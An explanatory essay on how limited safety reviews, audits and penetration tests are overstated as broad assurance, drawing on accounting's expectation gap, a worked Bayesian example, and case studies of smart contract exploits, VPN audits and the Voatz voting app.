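# How narrow safety reviews come to be read as broad assurance

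## What a safety review can and cannot show

A safety or security review is an examination of a system by people outside the organisation that built it. The reviewers spend a limited time checking one version of the system for particular dangers, then write down what they found. Developers, buyers and journalists often cite the result as if it settled whether the whole product is safe or the company trustworthy. People misread a review when they take it to support a wider claim than its scope, effort or date allows, and this can happen without anyone lying.

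Larkfield, an invented company, sells hospitals an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about their bills. It hires two outside testers for two weeks to find out whether a stranger can trick the assistant into revealing another patient's records. The testers work on version 2.1 through the public chat window and find nothing serious. Their nine-page report also lists what they did not test, including the link to the hospital's database and the accuracy of the answers. A month later, Larkfield adds "Independently tested for safety" to its sales page. The testers were independent and did test the assistant, but a hospital manager who reads that line will probably assume a much broader review than two people testing one chat window for two weeks.

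### Test, evaluation, audit, attestation, certification

Some of the confusion comes from terminology. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for this kind of work, formally defines testing, audit, attestation and certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues for outside audits of the leading AI companies, defines evaluation, the usual word among AI researchers. NIST, the US government's standards institute, wrote a plain-language guide to the ISO/IEC terms in 2018. It is clearest in explaining that a test produces information about a system but does not include a statement that the system meets a requirement, a distinction that sales pages blur.

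| Kind of review | What the reviewer concludes | Who may rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | How the system behaved on one or more characteristics, under a set procedure | Chiefly whoever ordered the test and knows the procedure |
| Evaluation | A measurement or description of a model, a system or the organisation running it, often with no pass mark | Readers able to judge the method |
| Audit | How far something meets requirements fixed beforehand, or whether an organisation's claims are accurate | Outsiders, at the level of confidence the auditor states |
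| Attestation (accountants' sense) | An independent accountant's opinion on a claim by management | The readers for whom the accountant wrote it, sometimes a restricted group |
| Certification | An accredited body's statement that something meets a published standard | Buyers, regulators and the public, within the scope on the certificate |

ISO/IEC use "attestation" for any formal statement that an object has met its requirements, including a manufacturer's statement about its own goods. Accountants use the word more narrowly, and theirs is the sense that software buyers usually meet. According to the ISO/IEC standard, even the assurance a certificate gives "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

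"Independent" has a stricter meaning than most readers would guess. Under the same vocabulary, a third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the product as a user. An outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, the same category as a company checking itself. If Larkfield directed its testers day by day, its sales page is wrong to say "independently", whether or not its claim about safety is correct.

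In AI, people use terms like "audit" and "assurance" even more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a survey of published audits of whole AI systems, looked for three conditions: independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard, and examination of system-level risks. The papers met only the third, which the survey required for inclusion. Over 66% of the "audits" were concepts or proposals, and as a group they looked more like evaluations than formal audits. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for technical examination alone and "assurance" for technical and organisational examination together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Other researchers call the combination an "audit". A buyer who reads that a model has passed an audit therefore can't tell from the word whether somebody checked a company against a standard or ran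 a set of prompts.

### The five limits

Whatever the name on the cover, five things bound every review: its object, its question, its effort, its date, and selection.

The object of a review is what the reviewers examined. Larkfield's testers examined version 2.1 through a chat window, but the hospital will run version 2.3 connected to its own database. Brundage and colleagues call treating the part as the whole "abstraction error" and describe several ways it can happen. A developer runs many models at once (internal research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for one customer), so a sound finding about the flagship may not hold for the rest. The same model can also behave differently when its instructions, filters or tools change. Safe components may combine into an unsafe system. And a company can guard its public interface well but leave the model's files exposed to thieves,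 who could then run the model without the public safeguards.

A safety review covers only the dangers its reviewers looked for. Testing whether an assistant leaks records does not show whether it misstates a payment deadline. NIST illustrates this with a coffee pot. If the aim is confidence in the pot's electrical safety, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is inadequate, however carefully the laboratory applies it.

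What a safety review finds depends on the testers' time, access and skill. Two competent people with ten working days will find only the tricks they can think of and try in that time. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that outside evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days, while certification in aviation takes months. They also note that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst the system can do. Testers can prove that a flaw exists by finding it, but if they find none, the system may still have flaws they missed.

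The date matters because the system changes after the report is written. If Larkfield ships an update on the Monday after the testers leave, their conclusion describes a version that no customer is using. The same authors estimate that an audit conclusion about a frontier AI system may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

Selection covers who chose the reviewer and what was made public. If Larkfield's testers had found a leak, the sales page would just not have mentioned their review. Most outside evaluations of frontier models are done under confidential contracts that each developer negotiates separately, so developers have substantial influence over timing, scope and publication.

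Whether reviewers write these limits down has practical consequences in American courts. Forensic laboratories use software to judge whether a suspect's DNA could be part of a mixed sample, and each laboratory must first run a validation study to establish the kinds of sample on which the software performs acceptably. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these studies as audits. It reports two federal cases in which the court excluded the software's output because the sample fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. But of the five published studies it examined, all could pass as compliant with the profession's standard, and none used the failures it had observed to set limits on use. The studies mostly tested the software in isolation, although an analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to a sample strongly affects the result.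 In another case, the court counted the software's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence. A judge who is told only that the software is compliant has no stated limit to enforce. Five studies are a small sample, however, and Jin and colleagues could judge only what the laboratories had put in their reports.

### The expectation gap

Accountants ran into this problem decades before AI developers did. They call it the expectation gap, the difference between what auditors do and what readers think they do. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), from ACCA, a global body of accountants, traces the term to a 1974 paper by Carl Liggio, then general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young. Liggio meant the difference between the performance accountants expected and the performance users of financial statements expected.

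Late that year the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, appointed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, began to study whether such a gap existed. Its *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978) concluded that it did. The commission found that users' expectations were generally reasonable, even though many users misunderstood the auditor's role, and that the burden of narrowing the gap fell mainly on auditors and on those who prepare and present financial information. This finding was awkward for the profession, which had set up and largely paid for the commission, and that is a reason to take it seriously.

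*The audit expectation gap*, Quick's 2020 review of 88 papers, lists recurring beliefs about audits. Readers take a clean opinion to mean that the company is financially sound. They expect an early warning of insolvency, and above all they expect auditors to catch fraud. Similar beliefs about safety reviews are easy to imagine. The audit profession has tended to blame the gap on public ignorance. Others blame auditors' slow response to rising expectations, or the self-interest of a profession that regulates itself.

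Quick describes a scheme, proposed by Porter in 1993, that divides the gap into a part caused by unreasonable expectations and a part caused by auditors falling short, either because the rules require too little of them or because they don't follow the rules. The scheme is hard to apply to AI evaluations at present because nobody has settled what an evaluator owes the reader, so nobody can say whether a disappointed reader expected too much.

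ACCA asked 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries what an auditor does. Only 34% picked the correct description, which is to give an opinion on whether the accounts are true and fair and free of material mistakes. The figure ranged from 48% in Greece to 25% in the UK, which is what guessing among the four options would produce. These results call for some caution because the wrong answers were close to the right one, saying that the auditor "verifies" the accounts rather than gives an opinion on them. Still, confusing the two is a small example of the expectation gap.

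In the same survey, 55% agreed that companies wouldn't fail if auditors did their job as they should. ACCA reads this as a belief that following existing standards would prevent failure, but respondents could also have meant that auditors ought to be doing a different job. Accountants have tried to narrow the gap by offering different levels of assurance, and researchers have run experiments to test whether readers notice the difference.

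### How far a clean review should move a belief

A little probability shows how much a misreading costs. Let p be the chance, before any review, that the product has a serious flaw. Let c be the share of possible serious flaws that lie within the review's scope, counting likelier flaws for more, and let d be the chance that the reviewers find a flaw that is in scope. A flaw then comes to light with probability c times d, and stays hidden with probability 1 − cd. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a product with a clean review is flawed anyway is:

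P(flaw | clean) = p(1 − cd) / [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 0.30, c is 0.4 and d is 0.7. These figures are invented, but they aren't harsh for a two-week review conducted through a chat window. Among 1,000 products like Larkfield's, 300 would have serious flaws. The reviewers would find the flaw in 28% of those (0.4 × 0.7), or 84, so 216 flawed products would get a clean report, as would all 700 sound ones. Of the 916 clean reports, 216 would belong to flawed products, so a clean report should lower a careful reader's estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to about 24%.

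The hospital manager assumes that the testers examined everything and would catch 95% of serious flaws. On those assumptions, only 15 of the 715 products with clean reports are flawed, so the chance of a flaw is about 2%. Both readers applied the same rule to the same result, but their estimates differ by a factor of eleven because the manager assumed the scope and detection rate that the other reader knew.

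Hiring better testers would help less than widening the scope. Even if testers caught every flaw within the current scope, the chance that a flaw remains after a clean review would still be about 20%, because 60% of the possible flaws lie outside it. Having the ordinary testers review the whole product would lower that chance to about 11%.

Selective publication can undo nearly all of this. Suppose Larkfield could commission up to three independent reviews and show only a clean one. A flawed product would get no clean report only if all three teams found the flaw, which happens with probability 0.28 cubed, or about 2%. So 293 of the 300 flawed products would get at least one clean report, and the chance of a flaw given one displayed clean report is about 29.5%, barely below the 30% the reader started with. If Larkfield had promised in advance to publish all three reviews, and all three had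 come back clean, the chance would be about 14%. The reviews and their findings could be identical in both cases, but the reader learns less when the company was free to hide unfavorable results.

These figures assume that reviewers never raise false alarms and that the reviews are independent. Allowing for false alarms may change the answer only slightly. If they are equally common for flawed and sound products, they cancel out of the single-review formula and the answer stays at 24%. If they affect one sound product in ten and no flawed ones, fewer sound products get clean reports and the answer rises to about 26%.

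Independence matters more, because three teams with the same brief will share the same blind spots. If a flaw outside one team's scope is outside everyone's, three published clean reports lower the chance of a flaw only to about 21%, compared with 14% if the teams were independent. Shopping for a clean report also helps the developer less in that case, because the extra reviews mostly repeat the first. The reader should then put the chance of a flaw at about 27%, compared with 29.5% if the teams were independent.

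The formula also assumes that each flawed product has only one flaw. If each had two, each with its own chance of discovery, a clean report would be stronger evidence, lowering the chance of a serious flaw to about 18%. The formula also ignores changes made after the review. If a later update has a one-in-ten chance of adding a new serious flaw, the 24% rises to 31%. That is lower than the 37% for an unreviewed product with the same update, but higher than the reader's estimate before the review.

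### Who gains when the limits disappear

A safety review's report often states the review's limits, but people then leave them out when they repeat the result. Each party that handles the result has a reason to omit them.

A developer's reason for citing a safety review is sales. NIST lists support for advertising and labelling claims among the ordinary uses of test and certification results. Brundage and colleagues say one benefit of rigorous audits is that the credentials can set a supplier apart when governments and regulated industries buy. They may well be right about rigorous audits, but credentials win contracts as short summaries, and a weak review can be summarized in the same words as a strong one.

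The buying organisation as a whole has the opposite interest, but the person filling in the procurement form may not. That person needs evidence that somebody competent checked the product, with less work than checking it themselves, and a defence if things go wrong later. An outside audit can provide both, since it documents that the adopter took reasonable care. A review that spells out its limits can be less convenient for this purpose, because somebody then has to address what it excluded.

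Reviewers want the next contract, and evaluators of frontier models also need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. This gives them a reason to soften a conclusion or to keep quiet when a client exaggerates one. But they also have reputations to protect and sometimes could be sued. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, reports a suggestion that AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors may be liable for false assurance. This protects the auditor, but a plain "yes" to a narrow question is easy to quote out of context. NTIA calls disclosure of an audit's scope and method critical.

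A journalist has room for only one sentence about the testing, so version numbers get left out. ACCA, citing the UK competition authority, notes that most people never read an auditor's opinion, so most of the public knows only what the journalist's sentence says about the review.

A two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how strongly reviewers can be drawn to favor their clients. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied environmental auditors who were chosen and paid by the industrial plants they audited. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. False reporting is worse than letting a client drop a caveat, and pollution has a legal limit and an instrument to measure it, which most AI risks lack, but the incentive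 to please the client is similar. When the researchers changed the arrangements to reward accuracy, auditors reported more truthfully, far fewer plants were falsely passed as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

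## Smart contract audits and the exploits that followed them

Blockchain software offers unusually good evidence of how people misread reviews, because its code and many of its audit reports are public, and anyone can trace stolen money. A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money by fixed rules. It is stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can send the contract instructions, so a stranger who finds a flaw may be able to empty it within minutes. A protocol is a set of contracts that together run a service, such as lending or currency exchange.

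### How an audit works

Santagata (2025) describes the procedure at OpenZeppelin, one of the best-known audit firms. The client and the firm first agree on which files are in scope and on the exact version of the code, which they identify by its commit hash, a string of characters unique to one saved state of the code. ChainSecurity's *Euler EthereumVaultConnector Audit* (2024) defines its scope precisely, listing two versions with the dates the auditors received them, the compiler version, and seven files, and excluding every other contract in the repository.

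At least two auditors then read the same code line by line, looking for faulty logic and for functions that the wrong person could call. They also run two kinds of automated tool: a static analyser, which scans the code for known patterns of error, and a fuzzer, which runs it on many random inputs to see whether anything breaks. The auditors rate each problem on a scale from critical to informational and send the client a private report. The firm checks the client's fixes once, then finalises the report and publishes it if the client wishes.

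The effort put into an audit varies widely. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) records six weeks of work. OpenZeppelin (2025) spent five days on code changes to Across, a cross-chain protocol, and Zellic's *Euler* (2023) covers two days on a single contract. Clients also differ in how they respond to the findings. OpenZeppelin raised 32 issues about the Across changes. The client fully resolved 11 and partly resolved four, but the only issue rated high was in neither group. A client may have good reasons for leaving an issue unresolved, but its code counts as audited whether or not it fixes the issue.

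Some smart contract reviews aren't audits in the ISO/IEC sense, which requires a standard fixed beforehand. yAudit's *Euler ERC20 Wrapper Locked* (2024) says that it did not evaluate the code against any standard or specification. It also did not examine operational security, and it assumed that holders of privileged accounts could be trusted.

### Team Finance

Team Finance runs smart contracts that lock crypto tokens for their owners. On 27 October 2022 an attacker took about $14.5 million through a function that moved locked deposits from version 2 of Uniswap, a token exchange, to version 3. The Record's *DeFi platform robbed of nearly $15 million in hack* quotes the company's announcement that the money had gone "through the audited v2 to v3 migration function". Blockworks' *DeFi Platform Exploited for $14.5M Despite Security Audits* reports that the company later called the auditor "reputable".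 Unlock Blockchain's *Security & Audits* adds that a spokesperson declined to name the firm.

Two firms, Hacken and Zokyo, had reviewed Team Finance's code that year. Hacken's *Why Team Finance was exploited for $14.5 million, despite its audit* lists the dates and files of both reviews. Hacken examined three files between 19 January and 2 February, months before Team Finance added the migration function. Zokyo examined the function and rated two problems critical in the report it delivered on 8 August. The code accepted any token address, and it was open to reentrancy, an attack in which a malicious contract calls a function again before the first call has finished. Team Finance replied that accepting any token was intended.

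According to Hacken, Zokyo came close to the real flaw but did not find it. The function did not check that the tokens and amounts a user asked to migrate matched what that user had locked. Zokyo's finding implied that the remedy was a list of approved tokens, but this would not have helped, since an attacker could have locked an approved token and done the same thing.

Hacken's post clears its own work and faults a competitor's, so it is not a neutral source, but readers can check the dates and file lists. Writing for a third audit firm, Halborn, Behnke (2022) also reports in *Explained* that the attacker locked a token to get past the function's validation. Anyone who was reassured by Hacken's audit overlooked its date. Zokyo's audit had the relevant function in scope, so the limit its readers overlooked was the effort that went into it. Team Finance eventually got the funds back.

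### Euler Finance

Euler ran a lending protocol, in which users deposit assets as collateral and borrow against them. If a user's debts grow too large for the collateral, someone else can liquidate the position by paying off debt in exchange for collateral plus a bonus. In March 2023 an attacker used liquidations to take about $197 million.

The flaw exploited in the $200 million attack on Euler Finance came from the repair of an earlier bug. Euler's *Euler smart contracts co-audited by Solidified and ZK Labs* reported that a three-week audit in spring 2021 had found four minor issues and no major or critical ones. Those auditors and all later ones missed a small bug that could have let a thief take the first deposit in a new market. An independent hacker known as Kankodu reported it in 2022 and received $50,000, according to The Block's *Whitehat claims a bug fix inadvertently led to the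 $200M Euler attack*. Euler's patch protected new markets, but some existing ones needed an adjustment. The developers therefore added a function called donateToReserves, which let users give their own assets to the protocol's reserves.

Euler Finance's *War & Peace* (2024), an account by one of the founders, traces the exploit to a missing health check. Other functions that reduced a user's collateral were supposed to end by checking that the remaining collateral still covered the debts, but the new function had no such check. The attacker built up a large position, donated so much collateral that the position became unhealthy, and then liquidated it. The liquidation bonus was worth more than the donation.

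Rumours soon spread on social media that donateToReserves was unaudited code, or even a back door that Euler's own developers had planted. The founder rejects both stories. Euler sent the patch to its most recent auditor, which also insured the protocol and stood to lose up to $10 million if something went wrong. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) reports that Sherlock, an audit provider that had examined the protocol, agreed to pay within a day of the attack. Its payment covered about 2% of the loss. (The attacker later returned nearly everything, and because the price of ether had risen in the meantime, the returned assets were worth about $240 million.)

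In the Gujarat experiment, paying auditors for accuracy made them more truthful. Euler's auditor already had a strong reason to be accurate, and it still missed the flaw. Veridise, another audit firm, notes that donateToReserves looks reasonable when read on its own. Few auditors would expect a user to profit by giving money away, and the loss depended on how the function interacted with the liquidation rules. With the benefit of hindsight, Veridise suggests listing every function that can change a balance and confirming that each one checks solvency before it finishes, which would have caught the bug.

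As with Zokyo's review, readers overlooked how limited the reviewers' effort was. Even a perfect scope statement would not have warned them, because the vulnerable function was in scope. The founder recalls that Euler bought many more audits than usual and that they "invariably came back with excellent feedback". But the audits from 2021 could not have covered a function written in 2022, so the number of audits overstated how thoroughly the code that held the money in March 2023 had been checked.

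### Balancer

Balancer is an exchange where traders swap tokens against shared pools. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained pools of its second version, Balancer v2, on nine blockchains. Estimates of the loss depend on what one counts. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) gives a figure of over $100 million. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) at OpenZeppelin give over $120 million, including losses from copies of Balancer run by other teams. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) cites an early estimate of about $128 million.

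The attackers exploited a rounding error. To compare two tokens of different value, the contract multiplied an amount by an exchange rate and dropped the fraction. According to Brener and colleagues, the attackers asked for 17 of a token's smallest units at a rate of about 1.058. The contract should have valued these at 17.99 but recorded 17, which was about 5.5% too low. The lost fraction would be negligible on a swap of 17 whole tokens, each made up of a billion billion such units. So the attackers first ran the pools down until almost nothing was left, then repeated the tiny swap many times within a single batch, underpaying each time.

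Four audit firms had reviewed Balancer v2. Certora (2025), which had worked with Balancer for four years, wrote after the attack that every version of the protocol had undergone multiple audits. That was true, but the firms had looked at different parts:

| When | Who reviewed | What was in scope | Relation to the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | The central vault and two early pool types | These pools did not use the exchange rates that made the rounding dangerous |
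| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | An early version of v2 | Flaw not yet present; the auditors found similar rounding problems |
| August–September 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to one pool type and its mathematics | New pool types with the flaw were outside the scope |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Linear pools | The auditors reported the flaw, with "undetermined severity" |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | Composable stable pools, the kind that attackers later drained | The mathematics library was explicitly out of scope |

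Trail of Bits, which had reported the flaw in one kind of pool, later reviewed the kind that attackers would drain, but that review excluded the relevant mathematics. Its report listed the exclusion under coverage limitations. Someone who counted the audits without noting what each one covered would naturally assume that together they covered the whole protocol.

According to Brener and colleagues, the original developers noted in a comment beside the rounding step that it would cause no error unless somebody replaced the function that supplied the scaling factor. Balancer's developers then added pools that did replace it, and a later version of the comment omitted the condition.

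A review can also go out of date while the code stays the same, because attackers learn new techniques. Trail of Bits recalls that in 2021 the industry did not regard rounding as a serious risk, and that its own auditors could not tell whether the rounding error was exploitable in the pools they were examining. Thieves began exploiting rounding errors widely in 2023 and 2024. The firm rated Balancer's handling of arithmetic "Moderate" in 2021 and would now rate code without a comprehensive rounding strategy "Weak".

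### KelpDAO

Kelp issues rsETH, a token backed by staked ether. Holders can move it between blockchains over a bridge, which locks tokens on one chain and releases them on another after receiving a verified message. Kelp's bridge used a messaging system from the company LayerZero and required only one verifier, which LayerZero ran, to approve each message.

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers, whom two security firms link to North Korea, took advantage of this. On 6 March 2026 they tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malicious code, and later used the developer's login sessions to reach the servers that supplied the verifier with blockchain data. They altered two of these servers to send false data to the verifier and correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. On 18 April they flooded an outside data provider with traffic, leaving the verifier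 dependent on the altered servers. The verifier approved a forged message, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

Nobody has publicly identified a bug in any of the smart contracts involved. OpenZeppelin observes that smart contract auditors don't typically check how a client has configured another company's system, or what happens if someone takes over the servers behind it. Sigma Prime, one of Kelp's auditors, had stated in *LRT-ETH Withdrawals* that it reviewed only the security of the code written in Solidity, a language for smart contracts, and gave no guarantees about how the contract functions. Its *rsETH Adapter*, another report for Kelp, warns that the findings reflect best effort within a limited time. That review found 13 issues, one of them critical.

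Kelp described the same work very differently. On its *Audits* page, it writes that "industry-leading experts" have "thoroughly evaluated the protocol's security and functionality". Kelp hid nothing, since it links to the reports directly below, but a reader has to open them to learn that "the protocol" meant its Solidity code. Again, the description doesn't state the limit on what was examined. The auditors reviewed the contracts, not the servers and the setting that the attackers targeted.

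Other organisations also relied on those audits. *rsETH (Arbitrum and Base) technical analysis*, posted on the governance forum of the lending protocol Aave, notes in one line that the audit firm MixBytes had reviewed the system. It also gives the bridge some attention when it discusses Kelp's use of LayerZero. After the theft, the attackers deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH with Aave and borrowed about $190 million against it. Staking Rewards, a ratings site, has since marked Kelp's bridge contract "Exploited", but the same page lists "extensive audit coverage" first among the token's key strengths.

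Accounts differ on how the bridge came to have a single verifier. OpenZeppelin writes that Kelp deployed it that way, using a common default, and never revisited the choice. LayerZero reports that Kelp had once required two verifiers and later changed to one. If LayerZero is right, a check of the settings at launch would have found them sound. LayerZero is an interested party, however. The day after the attack, its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed Kelp's configuration. The company later apologised for letting its verifier act alone on high-value transactions, as The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack* reports, and it no longer allows this.

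### "Most hacked projects had been audited"

The share of hacked projects that had an audit, which critics of audits often cite, is on its own almost no evidence of whether audits work. Suppose thieves hack 100 of 1,000 projects, and 70 of those 100 had an audit. If 900 of the 1,000 projects had one, thieves hacked about 8% of the audited projects and 30% of the others. If only 500 had one, thieves hacked 14% of the audited projects and 6% of the others. Audited projects were hacked about a quarter as often as the rest in the first case and more than twice as often in the second.

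Knowing how often audited and unaudited projects are hacked would help, but it wouldn't settle how well audits work. Projects that hold a lot of money attract more thieves and can afford more audits, which would make audits look harmful. Careful teams buy audits and also take other precautions, which would make audits look more effective than they are. A useful study would compare projects of similar size, age and type, and follow those that were never hacked as closely as those that were.

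It would also need a stricter definition of "audited". All four projects above count as "audited and hacked", but auditors had reviewed the exploited function only at Team Finance and Euler. At Balancer they had reported the flaw in one kind of pool but excluded the relevant mathematics from their review of another. At Kelp the contracts ran as coded. Grouping these cases together hides the difference between an auditor who missed a flaw and a reader who assumed that somebody had looked for it.

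Breakdowns of losses by cause are easier to find than comparisons of loss rates. Bonuccelli's *Beyond the Audit*, published by the audit firm Dedaub, attributes two thirds of the money stolen in a sample of 135 hacks to operational failures. Hacken counted $764 million in losses from 67 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, and attributed 88% to operational failures. The Kelp theft alone makes up 38% of the $764 million, so one large attack can strongly affect a quarter's figures.

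If only a third of serious flaws were in the code, even a perfect code audit would lower the 30% risk in the earlier Larkfield example to about 22%. Loss figures don't give that fraction directly, because they count dollars instead of flaws and cover projects where audits had often already removed code flaws. If code audits worked very well, most of the remaining losses would have other causes, which is roughly what Dedaub and Hacken report. Both firms also sell security services, and Dedaub's include operational security.

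### What auditors and their tools find

Auditors reply to their critics that the thefts they prevent don't make the news. Brener and colleagues report that OpenZeppelin's auditors found over 700 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities before launch. According to Santagata, the firm found more than 190 such issues in 400 audits in 2024, or a little under one for every two audits. Trail of Bits found three flaws in Balancer's third version that could each have let an attacker drain the vault, where the protocol keeps its tokens. These findings are strong evidence that audits remove dangerous bugs.

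The number of bugs found is weaker evidence of how many thefts audits prevent, because the firms rate the severity of their own findings and developers might have caught some of the bugs themselves. It also doesn't measure how many bugs the auditors missed, which is what someone about to deposit money would most want to know.

Public competitions offer one way to estimate what audits miss, because new people examine code that auditors have already reviewed. After the 2023 attack, Euler rebuilt its protocol, spent about $4 million on security, and then ran a contest with $1.25 million on offer. Euler Finance's *Securing Euler* reports that more than 600 participants found no problems of high or medium severity, although the company paid $200,000 for smaller ones. Euler later put about $3.5 million into live contracts and invited people to try to take it, but nobody had succeeded after 13 days.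 These results are encouraging, especially because the contestants were strangers with money to gain. But the contestants examined only the contracts in scope, and the new protocol had already gone through unusually heavy testing, so the results can't be used to judge an ordinary audit. Euler concludes that "No security process removes protocol risk".

Automated tools are best at finding errors that have a recognisable form, such as a number too large for the space allotted to it. None of the four attacks exploited an error of this kind. A scanner can detect that a function lacks a particular check only if someone has specified that the check belongs there. Deciding that a user who donates collateral must remain solvent requires understanding what a lending protocol is for.

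Rounding errors are an intermediate case. Trail of Bits' fuzzer found rounding problems in Balancer in 2021, but each was typically a loss of one unit in the wrong direction, and a unit is worth practically nothing. Someone still had to work out whether an attacker could shrink a pool and then repeat the error until it became profitable. Trail of Bits now advises developers to write down every rule the arithmetic must obey and test those rules by fuzzing. The older rule of thumb, that rounding should always favour the protocol, misses cases that arise only over several operations.

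Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that code obeys a stated rule. Certora proved for Euler's new version that a user's position cannot switch between healthy and unhealthy unless the user's balances or the asset prices change. Such a proof is much stronger than a failure to find a counterexample, but it covers only the rule that was stated and the model of the system used to state it. For a case like Kelp's, Runtime Verification's *Kelp DAO audit passed $292M left anyway* recommends modelling the whole system before launch, including what happens if a verifier fails. That suggestion is sensible, as is OpenZeppelin's conclusion that clients need continuous reviews, but audit firms' post-mortems often end by recommending a service the firm sells. Runtime Verification sells formal modelling, and OpenZeppelin sells continuous reviews.

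### What audit reports state

Auditors also point out that their reports state their scope, and they are mostly right. A reader of ChainSecurity's or OpenZeppelin's report can identify the exact code that the auditors examined, which makes smart contracts better documented than most products that carry a safety claim. The reader must still check whether the contract now holding the money runs the code in the report.

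Firms vary more in how they report methods and fixes. OpenZeppelin treats a summary of its methodology as optional, and Sigma Prime supplies the output of its automated tools on request. OpenZeppelin's summary for Across lists the number of resolved and partly resolved issues at each level of severity. According to yAudit's report, the Euler team made fixes in several code changes after seeing the findings, so the commit that the auditors first reviewed does not include them. These reports all come from established firms and are too few to show how common each practice is. Reports from less careful firms may well be worse.

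Severity ratings are particularly hard to compare. OpenZeppelin has a "critical" grade above "high", while Euler described bugs as "major" or "minor" in its 2021 announcement. In its review of Balancer v3, Trail of Bits rated the three flaws that could have emptied the vault "high", the highest grade it used. Balancer could therefore have truthfully advertised that the auditors had found no critical issues.

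## Penetration tests and security seals used in marketing

Audit firms publish many of their smart contract reports, but a company that hires penetration testers usually keeps the full report private. This is reasonable, since the report explains how to break into the company's systems, but it means customers have to rely on whatever summary the company gives them.

### From a full report to a sales line

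A penetration test is a time-limited attempt by hired specialists to break into an agreed set of systems, such as a website and the servers behind it. The client and the testers also agree beforehand on the number of days and on what the testers will know at the start. The client usually rules out some methods, which may include flooding a live service with traffic, because that could knock it offline, or tricking employees into giving up passwords. In a black-box test, the testers start with what any outsider can see, while in a white-box test they get the source code and internal documents, so they can spend their time looking for flaws instead of working out how the system is built.

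Criminals don't have to follow the terms of a penetration test. A company whose staff would give a password to a convincing caller can still do well in a test where the testers aren't allowed to phone staff.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company that sells hospitals a billing assistant, commissions a penetration test. The testers write a 40-page report. Larkfield asks them for a one-page letter to send to customers, and its marketing staff then add "Regularly tested by independent experts" to the sales page.

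| Detail | Full report | Letter to customers | Sales page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Login page and chat window of version 3.0, without the hospital's database | "The Larkfield platform" | Nothing |
| Effort | Two testers for five days | Nothing | "Experts" |
| Methods | No traffic floods, no approaches to staff | "Industry-standard methods" | Nothing |
| Findings | Eleven, two of them high severity | "No critical findings" | Nothing |
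| Fixes | One high-severity flaw fixed and retested, the other still open | "Larkfield is addressing the findings" | Nothing |
| Date | 3 to 7 March | March | "Regularly" |

Every entry in the table could be accurate. The letter omits most of what a careful customer would want to know, including the flaw that is still unfixed. The sales line also omits the result, so it would be true even if the testers had broken in every time.

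Larkfield could make its letter much more informative, with little benefit to attackers, by stating the version tested, the dates, the days of work and the excluded methods. The number of serious flaws still open is more sensitive, because attackers would learn from it that there is something to find.

A virtual private network (VPN) carries a customer's internet traffic through the provider's servers, and many providers advertise that they keep "no logs" of it. Providers use outside reviews to support this promise, which customers can't check. An auditor can inspect the settings on some of the servers, interview staff, and conclude that those servers kept no logs on the days of the inspection. The provider could start logging a week later, by mistake or under a court order, and customers would not notice. Advertising an "audited no-logs VPN" therefore presents a finding about some servers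 on certain dates as a promise about every server from then on.

### Voatz

Voatz is a US company whose smartphone app lets people vote. In 2018 West Virginia became the first US state to let some voters use it, and 144 military personnel stationed overseas voted with it. Voatz told the public that several technologies protected the votes, including a blockchain and a mixnet, which shuffles messages so that nobody can trace one to its sender.

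By the end of 2019, outsiders had reviewed Voatz five times. *Voatz Security Assessment Volume I of II* (Edwards, Smith and colleagues, 2020), a report by Trail of Bits, describes what each review covered. Trail of Bits was one of the firms that had reviewed Balancer.

| When | Reviewer | What the reviewer examined | Limits and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | A firm whose name Voatz redacted | The iPhone and Android apps | Apparently no source code and no servers; four low-severity issues |
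| October 2018 | TLDR Security | Cloud settings, company devices and general security habits | A shallow look at the system's design; four high-severity issues |
| December 2018 | ShiftState Security | Whether Voatz had followed best practice in West Virginia's election | No review of the app or its source code |
| August 2019 | National Cybersecurity Center, a private body | Whether the features met users' needs | The centre employed no technical security experts |
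| October 2019 | US Department of Homeland Security | Servers and logs, for signs that intruders had already got in | One week, no source code; no intruders found |

As far as Edwards and colleagues could tell, none of these reviewers had tried to find flaws in the software on Voatz's central server, which received the ballots. As at Balancer, the number of reviews gave a misleading picture of what they covered.

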